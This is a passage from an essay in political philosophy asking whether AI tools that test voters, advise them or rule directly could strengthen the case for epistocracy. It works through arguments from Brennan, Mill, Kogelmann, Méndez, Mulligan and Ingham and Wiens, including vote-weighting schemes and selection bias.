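# Could AI assessment tools revive the case for epistocracy?

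## What epistocracy is and where AI could enter

Epistocracy is a political system that distributes political power partly by competence or knowledge. The philosopher David Estlund formed the word from the Greek for knowledge in *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003). An epistocracy might let people vote only after they pass an examination, give extra votes to graduates, or allow a panel of experts to strike down laws. Its present-day defenders mostly want to keep elections, courts, bills of rights and an elected legislature, but they reject the rule that each adult citizen gets one vote of equal weight. The difference from democracy is one of degree, because modern democracies already bar children from voting on grounds of incompetence. For that reason Jason Brennan, the most prominent current defender of epistocracy, calls all democracies weakly epistocratic in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*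 (2011).

Arguments for epistocracy go back to Plato, who wanted philosophers to be kings. John Stuart Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), proposed extra votes for the educated. Critics have long replied that no one can measure political competence fairly, and that even a perfect measure would not give high scorers a right to rule the rest. Both objections date from a time when testing a citizen meant setting a written exam and having a clerk mark it. AI systems can now question each citizen at length, read through a politician's whole public record, or explain a ballot to anyone who asks. Whether they do these things well enough to matter is an empirical question, but we first need to ask which part of the argument for epistocracy each use would affect.

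### Epistocracy and its neighbours

People often confuse epistocracy with technocracy. Bertsou and colleagues, in a chapter of the handbook *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describe technocracy as decision making led by experts. Brennan, by contrast, argues in *Against Democracy*, an essay for The National Interest, that technocracy concerns how a government acts, typically through experts who manage citizens and run large social engineering schemes, while epistocracy concerns who holds power. On his usage, a democrat can favour technocracy and an epistocrat can oppose it. For example, an electorate that had passed an exam might well vote for a government that does very little.

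Democracies also hand many decisions to experts without becoming epistocracies. Central bankers set interest rates, and judges usually need law degrees. Their power is delegated, because a legislature elected by all adults created most of their posts and can narrow or abolish them. An epistocracy changes the electorate or puts a body whose members qualify by expertise above the legislature. Constitutional courts are a borderline case, and Brennan uses judicial review as his model for an expert veto.

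Landa and Pevnick (2025), in *Political Meritocracy and Democracy*, use "political meritocracy" for any scheme that empowers people well suited to rule, including unequal voting. The term is more useful if it refers only to choosing officials by examination. In the version they describe, applicants enter the lowest ranks of a bureaucracy through a standardised exam, their superiors promote them on results such as economic growth, and those at the top retire at a fixed age or after a fixed term. China and Singapore are partial models. Some proposals keep local elections, and others pair an elected chamber with one that members enter by exam. Defenders of exam-chosen officials expect longer time horizons and less partisan conflict, whereas defenders of unequal voting mainly expect better policy.

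### The argument in four steps

The case for giving competent voters more power runs like this:

1. Voters are often ignorant about politics, because one vote almost never decides anything and so gives its owner little reason to study.
2. Ignorant voting makes policy worse.
3. People have a claim against incompetent rule.
4. So political power should follow competence.

The economics behind step 1 fits on a line. For someone who votes in order to change the result, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Rationality of Voting* (2016), an entry by Brennan, gives the value of a vote as

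U = p[V(D) − V(R)] − C

where p is the chance that the vote breaks a tie, V(D) − V(R) is the difference in value between the two candidates, and C is the cost of voting. One of the more optimistic estimates puts p at about 1 in 10 million in a very close American state, and in a safe state it is vanishingly small. Suppose the better candidate would be worth $3,000 to a particular voter. At 1 in 10 million, her vote is worth three hundredths of a cent to her, which would not pay for a minute's reading.

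Brennan's claim that the same goes for altruists is less certain. If the better candidate would do a trillion dollars more good for the country, those same odds make a well-informed vote in a close state worth $100,000 to the public, so an altruist who lives there has good reason to study. But most Americans live where a single vote is far less likely to decide the election, and surveys do find that average levels of basic political knowledge are very low.

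How much follows from those surveys is disputed. *Rethinking Citizen Competence* (Klein and Porter, 2025) reviews newer, mostly American research and reaches a more favorable conclusion. It finds that citizens can learn a good deal about complex issues, even when the facts count against their party, and that corrections largely undo the effect of misinformation on people's beliefs. But this research shows what people learn when someone gives them information. Step 1 requires only that most people don't seek it out, and these findings don't contradict that.

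Step 2 is harder to establish than it looks, because ignorance need not harm policy. Suppose that, of a million voters, 980,000 toss a coin and 20,000 know the better candidate. The coin-tossers will typically split to within a thousand or two, so the informed 20,000 decide the election. Political scientists call this the miracle of aggregation. Showing that ignorance leads to bad policy therefore requires showing that uninformed voters err in the same direction. Brennan cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who found systematic mistakes about economics, and the political scientist Scott Althaus, who estimated what the American public would want if it were fully informed. Althaus found that these "enlightened preferences" differ from the public's actual ones. Brennan also cites Andrew Healy's finding that voters punish incumbents for bad weather. The weather result clearly shows voters going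 wrong together, but it is far from an estimate of the damage. Studies of democratic failure also don't show how well an epistocracy would run. Brennan concedes this, and suggests trying a voter exam in a single American state first, preferably one with little corruption, such as New Hampshire.

### Brennan's juries

For step 3, Brennan asks readers to imagine three bad juries. One ignores the trial and convicts anyway. Another half-follows the evidence, then convicts because of bizarre conspiracy theories. A third convicts a defendant because he is a Muslim. In each case the jurors later admit what they did. Hardly anyone thinks the state should enforce such verdicts, and from this Brennan infers what he calls the competence principle: it is presumptively unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to alter their prospects significantly, through decisions made incompetently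 or by an incompetent or morally unreasonable body.

The principle applies to how a decision is made, whether or not the decision is right. A jury that convicts a guilty man on a whim still wrongs him, even if the same jurors judged everyone else's case with care. Brennan argues that elections resemble trials in the respects that matter, because the stakes are high and the state imposes the outcome by force, including on children, foreigners and everyone who voted the other way.

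The analogy works better for the electorate as a body than for any one voter, because a single juror can often block a verdict, while a single voter can do almost nothing, as step 1 assumed. Brennan replies that a vote confers a status, an authorisation to share in fundamental decisions, and that a jury with committed racists on it loses its authority even if its other members are decent. That may be right, but a reason to reject a decision does not settle what the remedy should be. A judge who learned that the jurors had missed the evidence could dismiss them or have them hear it again, and the competence principle alone does not favour dismissal over a rehearing. Much of what AI might do to the case for epistocracy depends on this gap between rejecting a decision and choosing a remedy.

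Brennan deliberately moves from step 3 to step 4 with only a modest, negative claim, that a person's incompetence is a reason to withhold power from them. He is answering Estlund, who warned against inferring "she should be in charge" from "she knows better" and called this the expert/boss fallacy. In *Epistocracy*, an essay that Erraticus republished, Brennan says outright that knowledgeable people do not deserve to rule. He argues instead that everyone else deserves competent decisions.

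### Mill's extra votes

Mill's argument is bolder than this because he does think better judgement deserves more weight. When two people share an interest and disagree about it, one has to give way, and Mill thinks it should be the one with worse judgement. But his argument is also gentler, because it denies nobody the vote for lacking political knowledge. Mill thought that withholding the vote was a personal injustice and that it cut people off from the education political life gives them. He would still have excluded people who could not read, write and do simple arithmetic, and, on financial grounds, some others such as those on poor relief.

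The extra votes would go to university graduates and to people in occupations that Mill took as rough evidence of intelligence, such as employers, foremen, bankers, merchants and members of the professions. He rejected giving extra votes for property itself, except as a temporary measure. He also limited the extra votes so that the people holding them could never outvote everyone else combined, and he insisted on voluntary examinations through which even the poorest citizen could qualify for them. Estlund thinks this is the most challenging version of epistocracy to answer because it accommodates Aristotle's reply to Plato that a few wise people usually judge better with others than alone. Mill can accept that and give everybody a vote, but still ask why all votes should count the same.

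Mill treated occupation as a stopgap. He would have preferred to test education directly, but said that England lacked a "trustworthy system of general examination". He also thought it desirable that every voter know some geography and history, but he declined to require it, partly because there was no reliable way to test for it. He thought an attempt would end in "partiality, chicanery, and every kind of fraud". He was content to have each applicant copy an English sentence and do a sum in front of the registrar, because fixed rules and full publicity could prevent abuse of such a simple test. So one of his objections to a wider test was practical, and a better instrument might in principle remove it.

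### The forms an epistocracy could take

Brennan lists four forms of epistocracy. Under restricted suffrage, citizens may vote and stand for office only if they pass a test of basic political knowledge (for voters, a suffrage exam). Plural voting gives everyone a vote and gives additional votes to those who pass a test or meet another criterion associated with competence. Under an epistocratic veto, everyone elects the legislature, but an expert body, such as a board of economists, may strike down its laws. In enlightened preference voting, which the National Interest essay calls weighted voting, every voter takes a short quiz and supplies demographic details. Statisticians then estimate what the same public would choose if it were informed, and the government acts on the estimate.

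Brennan would borrow the test questions from the American citizenship exam or from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. Perhaps the most contested point in the debate is whether such questions identify competent voters.

A fifth scheme, López-Guerra's enfranchisement lottery, tries to make voters competent, whereas the others try to find competent voters or calculate what they would say. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the lottery excludes nearly everyone at random before each election, and the few who remain take a course of study and discussion before they vote.

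### Four roles for AI

AI could test voters, test officeholders, advise voters, or rule. These roles affect different steps of the argument for epistocracy, and some strengthen it while others weaken it.

An AI assessor is a system that scores a person's competence, character or conduct from a test, an interview or a public record. Using one on voters would leave steps 1 to 3 as they are and strengthen step 4, where Mill stopped. Brennan accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that any exam he can propose would be somewhat unjust, because reasonable people could dispute where it draws the line. He compares the injustice to that of voting-age laws, which also exclude some competent people. He adds that the injustice shrinks as the evidence for the exam improves, and that no reasonable person could object if the evidence were indisputable, which is a very high standard to meet.

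In one of his examples, Sally knows nothing about the candidates but votes for the one her sister supports, because she knows her sister is clever and reasonable. Sally may well be a competent voter, but she would fail a written test. An AI assessor that could interview every citizen might detect her competence by asking why she trusts her sister. Someone would still have to decide what counts as a good answer, so the discretion that Mill feared in a public official would pass to whoever builds and runs the system.

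Step 3 supports testing officeholders more strongly than testing voters, because a single decision by a minister or a judge can do serious harm. Brennan applies the competence principle to police officers, bureaucrats and politicians as well as to electorates. But if a test kept the worst candidates off the ballot, an ignorant electorate could do less damage, which would weaken step 2 and with it the case for restricting the vote. Requiring candidates to pass such a test is a form of epistocracy, while publishing a rating that voters may ignore is closer to advice.

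An AI voting adviser informs a voter about the choices on a ballot or recommends one. Stanford University's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a planned test of such a tool, an assistant from the nonprofit VoteMate that answers questions about the voter's actual ballot using election data and other nonpartisan sources. Such advice addresses step 1. It doesn't change the odds that a vote will matter, but it reduces the time needed to learn something about the choices. Someone who would never spend twenty hours researching a school board election might spend ten minutes. If enough people did this and learned enough, step 4 would have little left to fix.

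It would not solve every problem Brennan raises. Information helps the ignorant jury, but the conspiracy theorists and bigots may need something else. Many voters will probably take the recommendation and skip the explanation, which puts them in Sally's position. By Brennan's reasoning, they could still count as competent, provided the adviser is reliable and they have good reason to think so.

The last role is AI rule, in which an AI system makes binding political decisions because it is more likely to decide correctly. This accepts steps 1 to 3 but, in step 4, replaces the competent citizens with a machine that outperforms them. Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to this version. For some of them, the reason may be that no class of citizens would gain votes at the expense of another.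 Donahue still opposes AI rule, because a people ruled this way would have too little opportunity to build its own record of moral achievement. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) treats deference to such a system as "a new form of epistocracy" and raises a different worry. Citizens can normally withdraw the authority they grant, but nobody would seem qualified to resist a judgement that everyone took to be superintelligent.

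### Two meanings of legitimacy

Whether any of this would be legitimate depends on what "legitimate" means. In the descriptive sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) associates with the sociologist Max Weber, a regime is legitimate when its people believe in its authority. In the normative sense, it is legitimate when it has a justified right to rule, whatever its people believe. Brennan uses the normative sense when he calls a jury's decision legitimate if the government may permissibly enforce it.

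Opinion surveys measure only what people believe. Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* reports a 2021 survey by researchers at IE University in which 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support was above 75% among Chinese respondents, 40% among Americans and 31% among Britons. Opinion may have changed a good deal since then, but even unanimous support would show only that people accepted AI rule, not that the AI had a right to rule. Conversely, a suffrage exam might be justified and still fail because the public would not accept it.

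Philosophers disagree about what could confer a right to rule, and the choice of theory matters a great deal for AI. According to Joseph Raz, the normal way to justify an authority is to show that people act better on the reasons they already have when they follow its directives than when they judge for themselves. A ruler of proven accuracy, human or not, would largely meet that standard. Under Estlund's qualified acceptability requirement, by contrast, political power needs a justification in terms acceptable to all reasonable or qualified points of view, so accuracy that reasonable people can still doubt is not enough.

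Mill took a similar view when he wrote that extra votes must rest on grounds that the person with fewer votes "can comprehend". Estlund points out that Mill never says whether this condition is moral or practical, the practical reason being that people turn against an arrangement they find arbitrary. On either reading, a competence score would be hard to defend if nobody could understand how the system produced it.

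## Philosophical arguments about identifying competent voters

Mill decided against a wider exam for voters because he expected officials to abuse it. Recent critics raise problems that would remain even if officials were honest. Some argue that no exam can pick out the competent voters. Others argue that even an exam that perfectly picked out the more knowledgeable voters could produce an electorate that votes worse. An AI assessor could ease several of the difficulties with exams, but it would do very little to address the objection about worse voting, which is probably the strongest in this part of the debate.

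### The motive an exam cannot detect

Kogelmann (2022), in *Finding the Epistocrats*, argues that nobody can implement epistocracy because nobody can identify the people it would empower. He starts from Brennan's three examples of bad juries. Brennan's book *Against Democracy* (2016) adds two more, one that cannot follow the evidence and one that takes a bribe, and Brennan thinks electorates go wrong in all five ways. Yet his account of a competent voter requires only reasoning well and knowing current events and some social science. An electorate could meet that standard and still vote for racial segregation, or to take the property of everyone who failed the qualifying exam.

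Kogelmann therefore also requires competent voters to know which policies are morally permissible, and to want to vote accordingly, because people often know what is right and do something else. Brennan can hardly reject these requirements, since his own examples of bad electorates include bigots and bribe-takers. If an epistocrat defined competence as knowledge alone, the exam would not address two of the five bad electorates.

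Most of this longer list looks testable. Knowledge of facts is easy to test, and psychologists have standard tests of reasoning. Moral knowledge is harder to test, since experts disagree about whether, say, eating meat is wrong. Kogelmann thinks an exam could instead ask people to apply an ethical theory to a case, and treat skill at this as a rough sign of moral knowledge. But he doesn't think an exam can test motive, because everyone who wants a vote will answer yes to a question like "Do you always try to act justly?"

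An AI assessor could improve assessment of the testable parts. It could ask follow-up questions about a memorised answer, or notice that someone applies one standard to her own party and another to the opposition. It would help much less with motive, because it would still rely on testimony from a person who wants its approval. Long interviews may catch careless liars, but an applicant could rehearse with another AI system for as long as she liked.

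The state might look at behaviour instead. Experimental philosophers studying whether ethics professors behave better than other professors listed behaviours such as giving blood, giving to charity and phoning one's parents. These are only loose signs of moral motivation. For example, Americans can deduct charitable gifts from their taxes, and a person with excellent motives may have no money to give. Even if volunteering did go along with moral motivation, that would be only because other people had little reason to volunteer. Once a certain number of hours earned a vote, people who wanted a vote would start volunteering, and after an election or two the state could learn very little about people's motives from whether they volunteer.

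Kogelmann argues that some people would work unpaid every month for a vote, even though one vote almost never decides anything. He says that people who vote today can't be doing it to change the result either. In his view, they mostly vote to express support for a side, much as sports fans do, and some fans spend a great deal of time and money on their teams. His argument requires only enough such people to dilute the pool.

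An AI assessor could combine hundreds of small signs of competence from a person's record, which would be hard to fake. But if the state publishes what the system rewards, people will learn to supply it with help from their own AI advisers. If the state keeps the criteria secret, citizens will lose their votes without knowing why, which Kogelmann calls "deeply objectionable". Publishing the system's code might not help, because a machine-learned score can be open to inspection and still be impossible for an ordinary citizen to follow. The state would also have to watch its citizens closely to collect the record.

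### Whether the motive matters

Brennan believes political scientists have already shown that people vote for what they take to be the national interest, however they behave elsewhere. If so, a competence exam doesn't need to test voters' motives, because nearly everyone who passes will have decent ones.

Another critic, Piero Moraro, accepts this finding but expects it to fail under epistocracy. He argues that people give up little by voting morally when their vote is unlikely to matter, and that a smaller electorate makes each vote matter more. Kogelmann rejects the argument. In one experiment, some people who had voted selfishly when they were more likely to decide the outcome voted morally when their chance was one in eleven. No realistic epistocracy would give each voter a chance nearly that high.

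His own answer is that the studies Brennan cites don't show what Brennan needs them to show. Many are about opinions, not votes. Several do rule out self-interest, but they explain people's views by party loyalty or racial prejudice instead. One found that racial intolerance and political conservatism explained white Americans' opposition to busing (sending pupils to more distant schools to integrate the schools) better than self-interest did. The best evidence for Brennan is that people vote on the national economy more than on their own finances. But someone who backs a racist candidate because he will be good for growth is also voting in the national economic interest. His objection seems right, so an epistocrat can't simply assume that voters have good motives.

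An epistocrat could still argue that an exam would help by screening out ignorant, irrational and confused voters, since two sources of injustice, immorality and corruption, seem better than five. Kogelmann replies that fewer sources of injustice can still produce more injustice. He compares a car with five faults that could kill the driver to a car with two. The second car is more dangerous if its faults occur more often. Similarly, an electorate that had passed an exam might commit injustice more often than a democratic one if knowledge happened to correlate with weak moral motivation. Kogelmann says he does not know whether such an electorate would do so, and that the evidence to settle the question is missing.

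This concession narrows his conclusion a good deal. His abstract states flatly that epistocracy cannot be implemented, but his argument rules out only an epistocracy of the fully competent, which no defender of epistocracy needs. Brennan wants something better than democracy. Whether an imperfect exam would produce that is an empirical question, which an AI assessor might make easier to study even if it could never detect a motive.

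### Who writes the exam, and what passers would not know

Even an exam that tests only knowledge requires someone to choose the questions. Mulligan defends epistocracy in *Plural Voting for the Twenty-first Century* (2018) but thinks nobody knows what to put on such an exam. He doubts that knowing how a bill becomes law makes anyone a better judge of policy, and asks how an examiner should treat an expert economist who cannot find Iraq on a map. The legal scholar Ilya Somin worries that whoever sets the questions could slant them to serve some group's interests. Brennan himself has called the exam "ripe for abuse and institutional capture".

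Méndez (2021), in *An Epistemic Problem for Epistocracy*, reports Somin's worry and considers it solvable. She objects instead that epistocrats have never settled what the exam should measure. On one reading, competence is a skill. A competent voter would reliably choose well, just as a competent archer reliably hits the target in normal light and wind. General knowledge questions can't test this. Examiners would have to watch people vote in a long series of exercises to rule out luck, and Méndez thinks this would cost too much.

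An AI assessor might well remove the cost of such testing. It could take every citizen through dozens of simulated elections, each with its own candidates, briefings and misleading advertisements. But to mark a simulated vote, the examiner needs to know which candidate was better. Méndez cites the political theorist Hélène Landemore's point that it is hard to find a benchmark for political competence other than how much people know. The designers could build a right answer into each simulation, but the test would then measure agreement with them.

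Méndez concludes that by competence epistocrats must mean having relevant information, and argues that the people who passed a competence test would lack some of it. She separates the content of a policy from its form, which is how the state carries it out. For example, economists may know which cash benefit would do most to reduce child poverty, but parents who live on that benefit know whether a weekly payment or a yearly lump sum would suit them, and whether they could cope with the application. An electorate drawn from a fairly uniform elite would be good at judging content but poorly informed about form, because preferences about form come from daily life. So it would not be fully competent by the epistocrats' own definition. Méndez calls this the Information Gap Problem.

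The gap is real but may be narrow, because governments already run surveys and consultations, and elected legislatures are also elites. Her argument also applies less directly to plural voting than to restricted suffrage, since parents on benefits can still vote under plural voting.

AI could narrow the gap further by interviewing very large numbers of people about how policies work for them. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* accepts that judgements collected this way could represent a population reasonably well, but treats them as tools to help a public understand what it thinks and warns against making them binding. If they are not binding, an electorate of people who had passed an exam could read the results and ignore them, because the people interviewed would have no votes to withhold. AI could also carry information from experts to everybody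 else. Méndez prefers that remedy and points to participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend part of a public budget, and deliberative polling, in which a sample of citizens discusses an issue before giving its opinion. She adds that taking away people's votes would leave them with even less reason to learn about politics.

### Weighting votes without an answer key

Mulligan offers a way to do without an exam. He begins with Condorcet's jury theorem, a result from 1785 on which many defenders of democracy rely. If each voter independently has the same better-than-even chance of being right, a majority becomes more and more reliable as the group grows. With a 60% chance each, 11 voters choose correctly about 75% of the time and 101 voters about 98% of the time. But people are not equally likely to be right, and once they differ, one person one vote is usually not the best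 rule. The best rule, if votes are independent, gives each person a weight of

w = log[p / (1 − p)]

where p is that person's probability of choosing correctly.

In Mulligan's example, a patient must choose between two treatments. Four interns each have a 60% chance of picking the right one, and a specialist has a 75% chance. If all five votes count equally, the patient has a 73.4% chance of surviving, so he would do better to follow the specialist alone. The best rule gives each intern's vote a weight of about 0.41 and the specialist's a weight of about 1.10, so the specialist prevails unless all four interns disagree with her. Under that rule, his chance of surviving is 76.3%.

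For voters, nobody knows p. Mulligan borrows a procedure named Q, which Eyal Baharad and colleagues developed in research on artificial intelligence, to estimate it from voting records alone:

1. Give every voter a provisional competence, such as 0.6.
2. From these figures and the votes, work out how likely each option in each past election is to have been the right one.
3. Re-estimate each voter's competence by how well her votes fit those probabilities.
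4. Repeat until the figures stop changing.

Q, a method of weighting votes by estimated competence, rests on the idea that a voter who stands alone against 120 million others is probably wrong, while a voter on the losing side of a near tie may well be right. Mulligan simulates eleven elections with seven voters, whose competences range from 0.25 to 0.90. Equal voting gets six elections right. Q estimates the competences fairly closely without access to the right answers, and its weights get all eleven right.

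This is an ingenious reply to Kogelmann. Q does not require detecting motives, because someone who knows what is right and votes otherwise will build up a poor record like anyone else who votes wrongly. It also requires no exam or examiner. Mulligan adds that if citizens were equally competent, Q would show this and give them equal votes.

Two features of the simulation make its result less impressive. One voter happened to be right in all eleven elections, and Q gives her a weight of 4.60, while the absolute values of the other six voters' weights total only 5.22, so she comes close to deciding the outcome by herself. Mulligan also tests the weights on the same elections he used to estimate them, which is easier than predicting new ones.

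A more serious problem is that Q can't distinguish accurate voting from party loyalty. Suppose that 60% of voters always back the Blue party out of habit and 40% always back the Red party. Starting from equal competences of 0.6, Q's estimates imply that Blue was right in every election, that Blue voters are almost infallible and that Red voters are almost always wrong. Red voters then receive negative weights, so their ballots count in favour of Blue. This example is compatible with Mulligan's only assumption, that a unanimous electorate is more likely to be right than wrong. Q works when voters make their mistakes independently. But step 2 of the epistocrats' case is that voters make the same mistakes, and Mulligan says so too when he rejects the miracle of aggregation. If they are right, Q will give the most weight to voters who make the most common mistake.

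More powerful AI would not obviously fix this. Mulligan says the calculation doesn't require much computing power, so speed isn't the obstacle. A better model could detect and discount blocs of people who vote alike. But they may vote alike because they watch the same channel or because they have all noticed the same truth, and it is impossible to tell which from the votes alone.

Q would also end the fully secret ballot, because the electoral authority would have to record how each person voted. Mulligan would classify the weights so that nobody could use a larger one to claim superiority over others. Citizens could know the general rule but not their own weight. Mulligan says he has "no idea" whether the scheme would improve real political results.

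### Testing how people reason

Gibbons (2022), in *Is Epistocracy Irrational?*, gives the reply that AI would help most. He answers critics who argue that better-informed citizens reason worse. Much research in political psychology does find that better-informed citizens are more partisan, and more inclined to seek out evidence they agree with and find fault with the rest.

Gibbons thinks the critics read too much into these studies. In the best-known ones, the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge counted people as sophisticated if they scored in the upper half on a seventeen-question quiz, with questions such as what share of Congress can override a presidential veto. We can learn little from that group about the sort of person who might sit on an expert council. In the same data, the least informed third held views as extreme as those of the most informed. Partisanship, rather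 than knowledge, may be what makes people biased, since strong partisans have a reason both to collect facts and to defend their side. If so, some well-informed people will be free of the bias, and a good enough test could find them.

He suggests measuring whether people resist confirmation bias, change their minds when the evidence goes against them, and can fairly state the best case for a view they oppose. He warns against cheaper substitutes such as general tests of cognitive reflection, because there is some evidence that high scorers are more prone to political bias. The direct tests would take too long and cost too much for a whole electorate, so he concludes that restricted suffrage and plural voting are probably not feasible in this form. The tests would be practical for a veto council because it has few members.

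If an AI assessor can hold a searching, hour-long conversation for very little money, then the cost of testing whole electorates, which one defender of epistocracy considered a decisive objection, may no longer rule it out. Tests that ask people to state the opposing case are also harder to fake than questions about motive, because people cannot state a case well without understanding it. But these tests show how well people can reason when their right to vote depends on it, and those people may return to their usual habits in the polling booth. Experiments on AI systems are needed to find out how accurately they can measure such traits.

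Even a perfect test of reasoning would not be a test of good voting. *Rational Incompetence of Voters* (Cato, 2025) shows that reasonable and informed voters can still be incompetent when they receive asymmetric signals, even if none of the information misleads them, and that the same is true of experts. Gibbons similarly allows that sensible people can form a foolish committee, though he notes that by the same logic a committee of stubborn people may do well.

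Gibbons's safer suggestion is to favour institutions with a track record. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who finds that independent central banks deliver lower inflation and steadier growth than politically controlled ones, and that appointed city treasurers manage money better than elected ones. These institutions use delegated power, which most democrats already accept, and they provide little support for a suffrage exam.

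### The demographic objection

The demographic objection starts from the fact that more people will pass any test of voter competence in some groups than in others. Brennan expects that an American exam, even one he designed, would at first pass a disproportionate number of white, educated, employed and well-off men. Unequal schooling is one obvious reason, and it has long played a part in literacy tests. Some critics consider the resulting electorate unjust in itself. Others expect it to decide badly, either because it neglects the people it leaves out or because its members share the prejudices of their class.

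Politicians can neglect a group without malice. In the 2020 American election, 70.9% of eligible white voters cast a ballot, compared with 58.4% of other eligible voters, so democracy also favours some groups. But Kogelmann points out that politicians must still consider that people who didn't vote might do so next time. Politicians don't face that possibility with people who are barred from voting because they failed an exam.

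Estlund used the objection against Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. An obvious fix is to adjust the votes until each social group has its proper share, but Estlund thought a doubt would remain, because educated people might differ from others in some damaging way that nobody had noticed or recorded. He called this suspicion "not crazy" without endorsing it, and thought it was perhaps reasonable enough to deprive the scheme of legitimacy.

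Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy* (2021), endorse the demographic objection outright and generalise it. They grant that knowledge makes any given person more likely to vote correctly, meaning for the better option by whatever standard the epistocrat prefers, but they deny that people with knowledge are therefore more likely to vote correctly than people without it. Similarly, statins reduce the risk of heart disease, yet people who take them may have more heart disease than people who don't, because doctors prescribe them to patients at high risk. Statisticians call this selection bias, and it arises whenever the thing that leads people into a group also affects the result in some other way.

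Unequal opportunity can bias a test of voter competence. Suppose that members of a dominant racial group are more likely to go to university and so to pass an exam in economics. Suppose also that Party A is the better choice at this election, and that Party B has a history of stirring up racial division. In the familiar version of the objection, prejudice might draw some of the people who pass towards Party B. But even without prejudice, they could be more likely than minority voters to choose Party B. Minority voters may distrust Party B because of its past, or belong to unions with old ties to Party A, and so vote correctly for reasons unrelated to what makes Party A better this time. An AI assessor that interviewed the people who passed would find nothing wrong with them, because they only lack a bias that happens to favour the better party at this election.

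Differences in motivation would also skew who passes a voter competence exam, even if everyone had the same schooling. Learning about politics brings a voter almost no practical benefit, so many of the people who do it probably enjoy having their opinions confirmed or want facts to use in arguments. If so, an exam on the candidates' positions would select committed partisans and exclude people without strong views who might have responded to evidence.

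### An invented example

A test that measures political knowledge without error can make an electorate worse. In an invented example, 1,000 voters, 600 in group A and 400 in group B, choose between two options.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Share who would vote correctly | 40% | 75% | 54% |
| Number who pass the test | 360 | 80 | 440 |
| Share of passers who would vote correctly | 42% | 80% | 48.9% |
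| Share of those who fail who would vote correctly | 37% | 73.75% | 58% |

In each group, the people who pass vote better than the people who fail, but across the whole population they vote worse, because the test changes the mix of groups. Group B makes up 40% of the voters but only 18% of those who pass. The better option wins by 540 to 460 when everyone votes but loses by about 225 to 215 when only those who pass vote.

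The test in this example already makes no mistakes, and its accuracy makes the result worse. If the state admitted half of each group by coin toss, 54% of the new electorate would vote correctly, the same share as before. If it used true test results for half the people and coin tosses for the rest, the share would be 51.6%. If it used true results for everyone, the share would be 48.9%. An AI assessor that measured knowledge better than any written exam could therefore leave the country worse governed.

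Reweighting by group would help. If the passers from each group together had voting power equal to that group's share of the population, 60% for A and 40% for B, then 57.2% of the weighted vote would be correct, which is better than under universal suffrage. But each passer in group B would have three times the voting power of each passer in group A. The state would also need to know which groups matter. It can record race, income and education, but it has no record of who studies politics to win arguments. Ingham and Wiens raise this objection to enlightened preference voting, which adjusts for demographic details in much the same way. An AI assessor could probably record more than a census does, including some signs of partisanship. This would reduce the problem but not remove it, and people would learn to hide whatever lowered their weight.

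Better questions would help more. Suppose another exam covered something that matters to this decision and that group B knows more about. If it passed 200 people in group A, 60% of whom vote correctly, and 280 in group B, 80% of whom do, then 71.7% of the new electorate would vote correctly. But we know this exam is better only because the example states who votes correctly. In a real election, people disagree about which option is better, so examiners have nothing to check their questions against. An AI assessor trained to predict correct voting would have the same problem, because somebody would first have to label past votes as correct or incorrect. That person would have more influence over the electorate than anyone who only wrote exam questions.

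Informing all voters avoids these problems. If an AI voting adviser made all the voters in each group as well informed as the passers, 57.2% would vote correctly, the same as with reweighting, and nobody would lose a vote. This assumes that the passers vote better because of what they know. Ingham and Wiens make a similar point about López-Guerra's lottery. If everyone drawn takes the course and then votes, the voters differ from the public only in what they have learned. Brennan's version also requires them to pass a test after the course, which brings back the selection bias. An AI adviser could bring it back too if mainly partisans used it, but the bias would be milder because the others could still vote.

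### How far the objection reaches

Ingham and Wiens argue that this reasoning still lets us trust experts on some questions, because selection bias matters only if competence goes along with another trait that leads to worse decisions. Bridge engineers may differ from the general population in class or sex, but neither affects their judgement of which bridge will stand, and a panel can exclude anyone with a financial interest. Political choices are different because so many traits affect them.

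Ingham and Wiens conclude that we have no reason to take epistocracy seriously as a practical proposal. That seems slightly too strong. If we knew nothing about the other traits, the fact that knowledge helps would still be a modest reason to expect the people who pass to do better. But research on partisanship suggests that at least one of those traits has the opposite effect, and nobody has shown which effect is larger. That uncertainty is enough to put the burden of proof on the epistocrat.

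In *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?*, Adam Gibbons (2025) argues that if we lived under an epistocracy, the same objection would count against introducing universal suffrage. The newly enfranchised would have biases of their own, and nobody could say in advance whether these outweighed whatever they contributed to the decision. The objection would also apply to proposals to lower the voting age, give young people's votes extra weight or put central banks under elected control, when reformers promise better decisions. It would even have undercut the argument that women's suffrage would improve government, though not the argument from justice.

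Gibbons considers two replies. The first is that democracy may be valuable in itself, while epistocracy is not. He answers that even people who believe this usually accept undemocratic procedures that are necessary to prevent very bad results. The second is that democracies have a long and fairly good record, while epistocracy is untested. Gibbons accepts the record but denies that we can infer from it what a particular new reform would do. He adds that some institutions run by experts, such as central banks, also have good records.

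Gibbons is largely right about the logic, and critics of epistocracy had already conceded much of it. Ingham and Wiens say that their objection gives no reason to endorse universal suffrage, and Estlund says that invidious comparisons between voters can support neither equal votes nor unequal ones. But in practice, Gibbons's reply does little to support a suffrage exam. He admits that the success of central banks is weak evidence for exams or veto councils, so an epistocrat who wants to introduce one in an existing democracy still has to show that it would improve on a system that works tolerably well. The democrat can no longer claim that equal voting is best because it produces better decisions than any exam could. Anyone who defends equal votes as a matter of right needs an argument that would hold even if the exam worked.

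## Philosophical arguments about equality and the right to rule

Many philosophers would reject epistocracy even if an AI assessor could measure political competence without error and the people it passed would vote better than the public as a whole. The demographic objection and Kogelmann's doubts about the exam would no longer apply, but these philosophers deny that knowing best gives anyone a right to rule.

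### Experts and bosses

Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), sets out the argument that these philosophers have to answer:

1. Political questions have true answers.
2. Only a small elite knows them.
3. If political questions have true answers, the people who know them should rule.
4. So the elite should rule.

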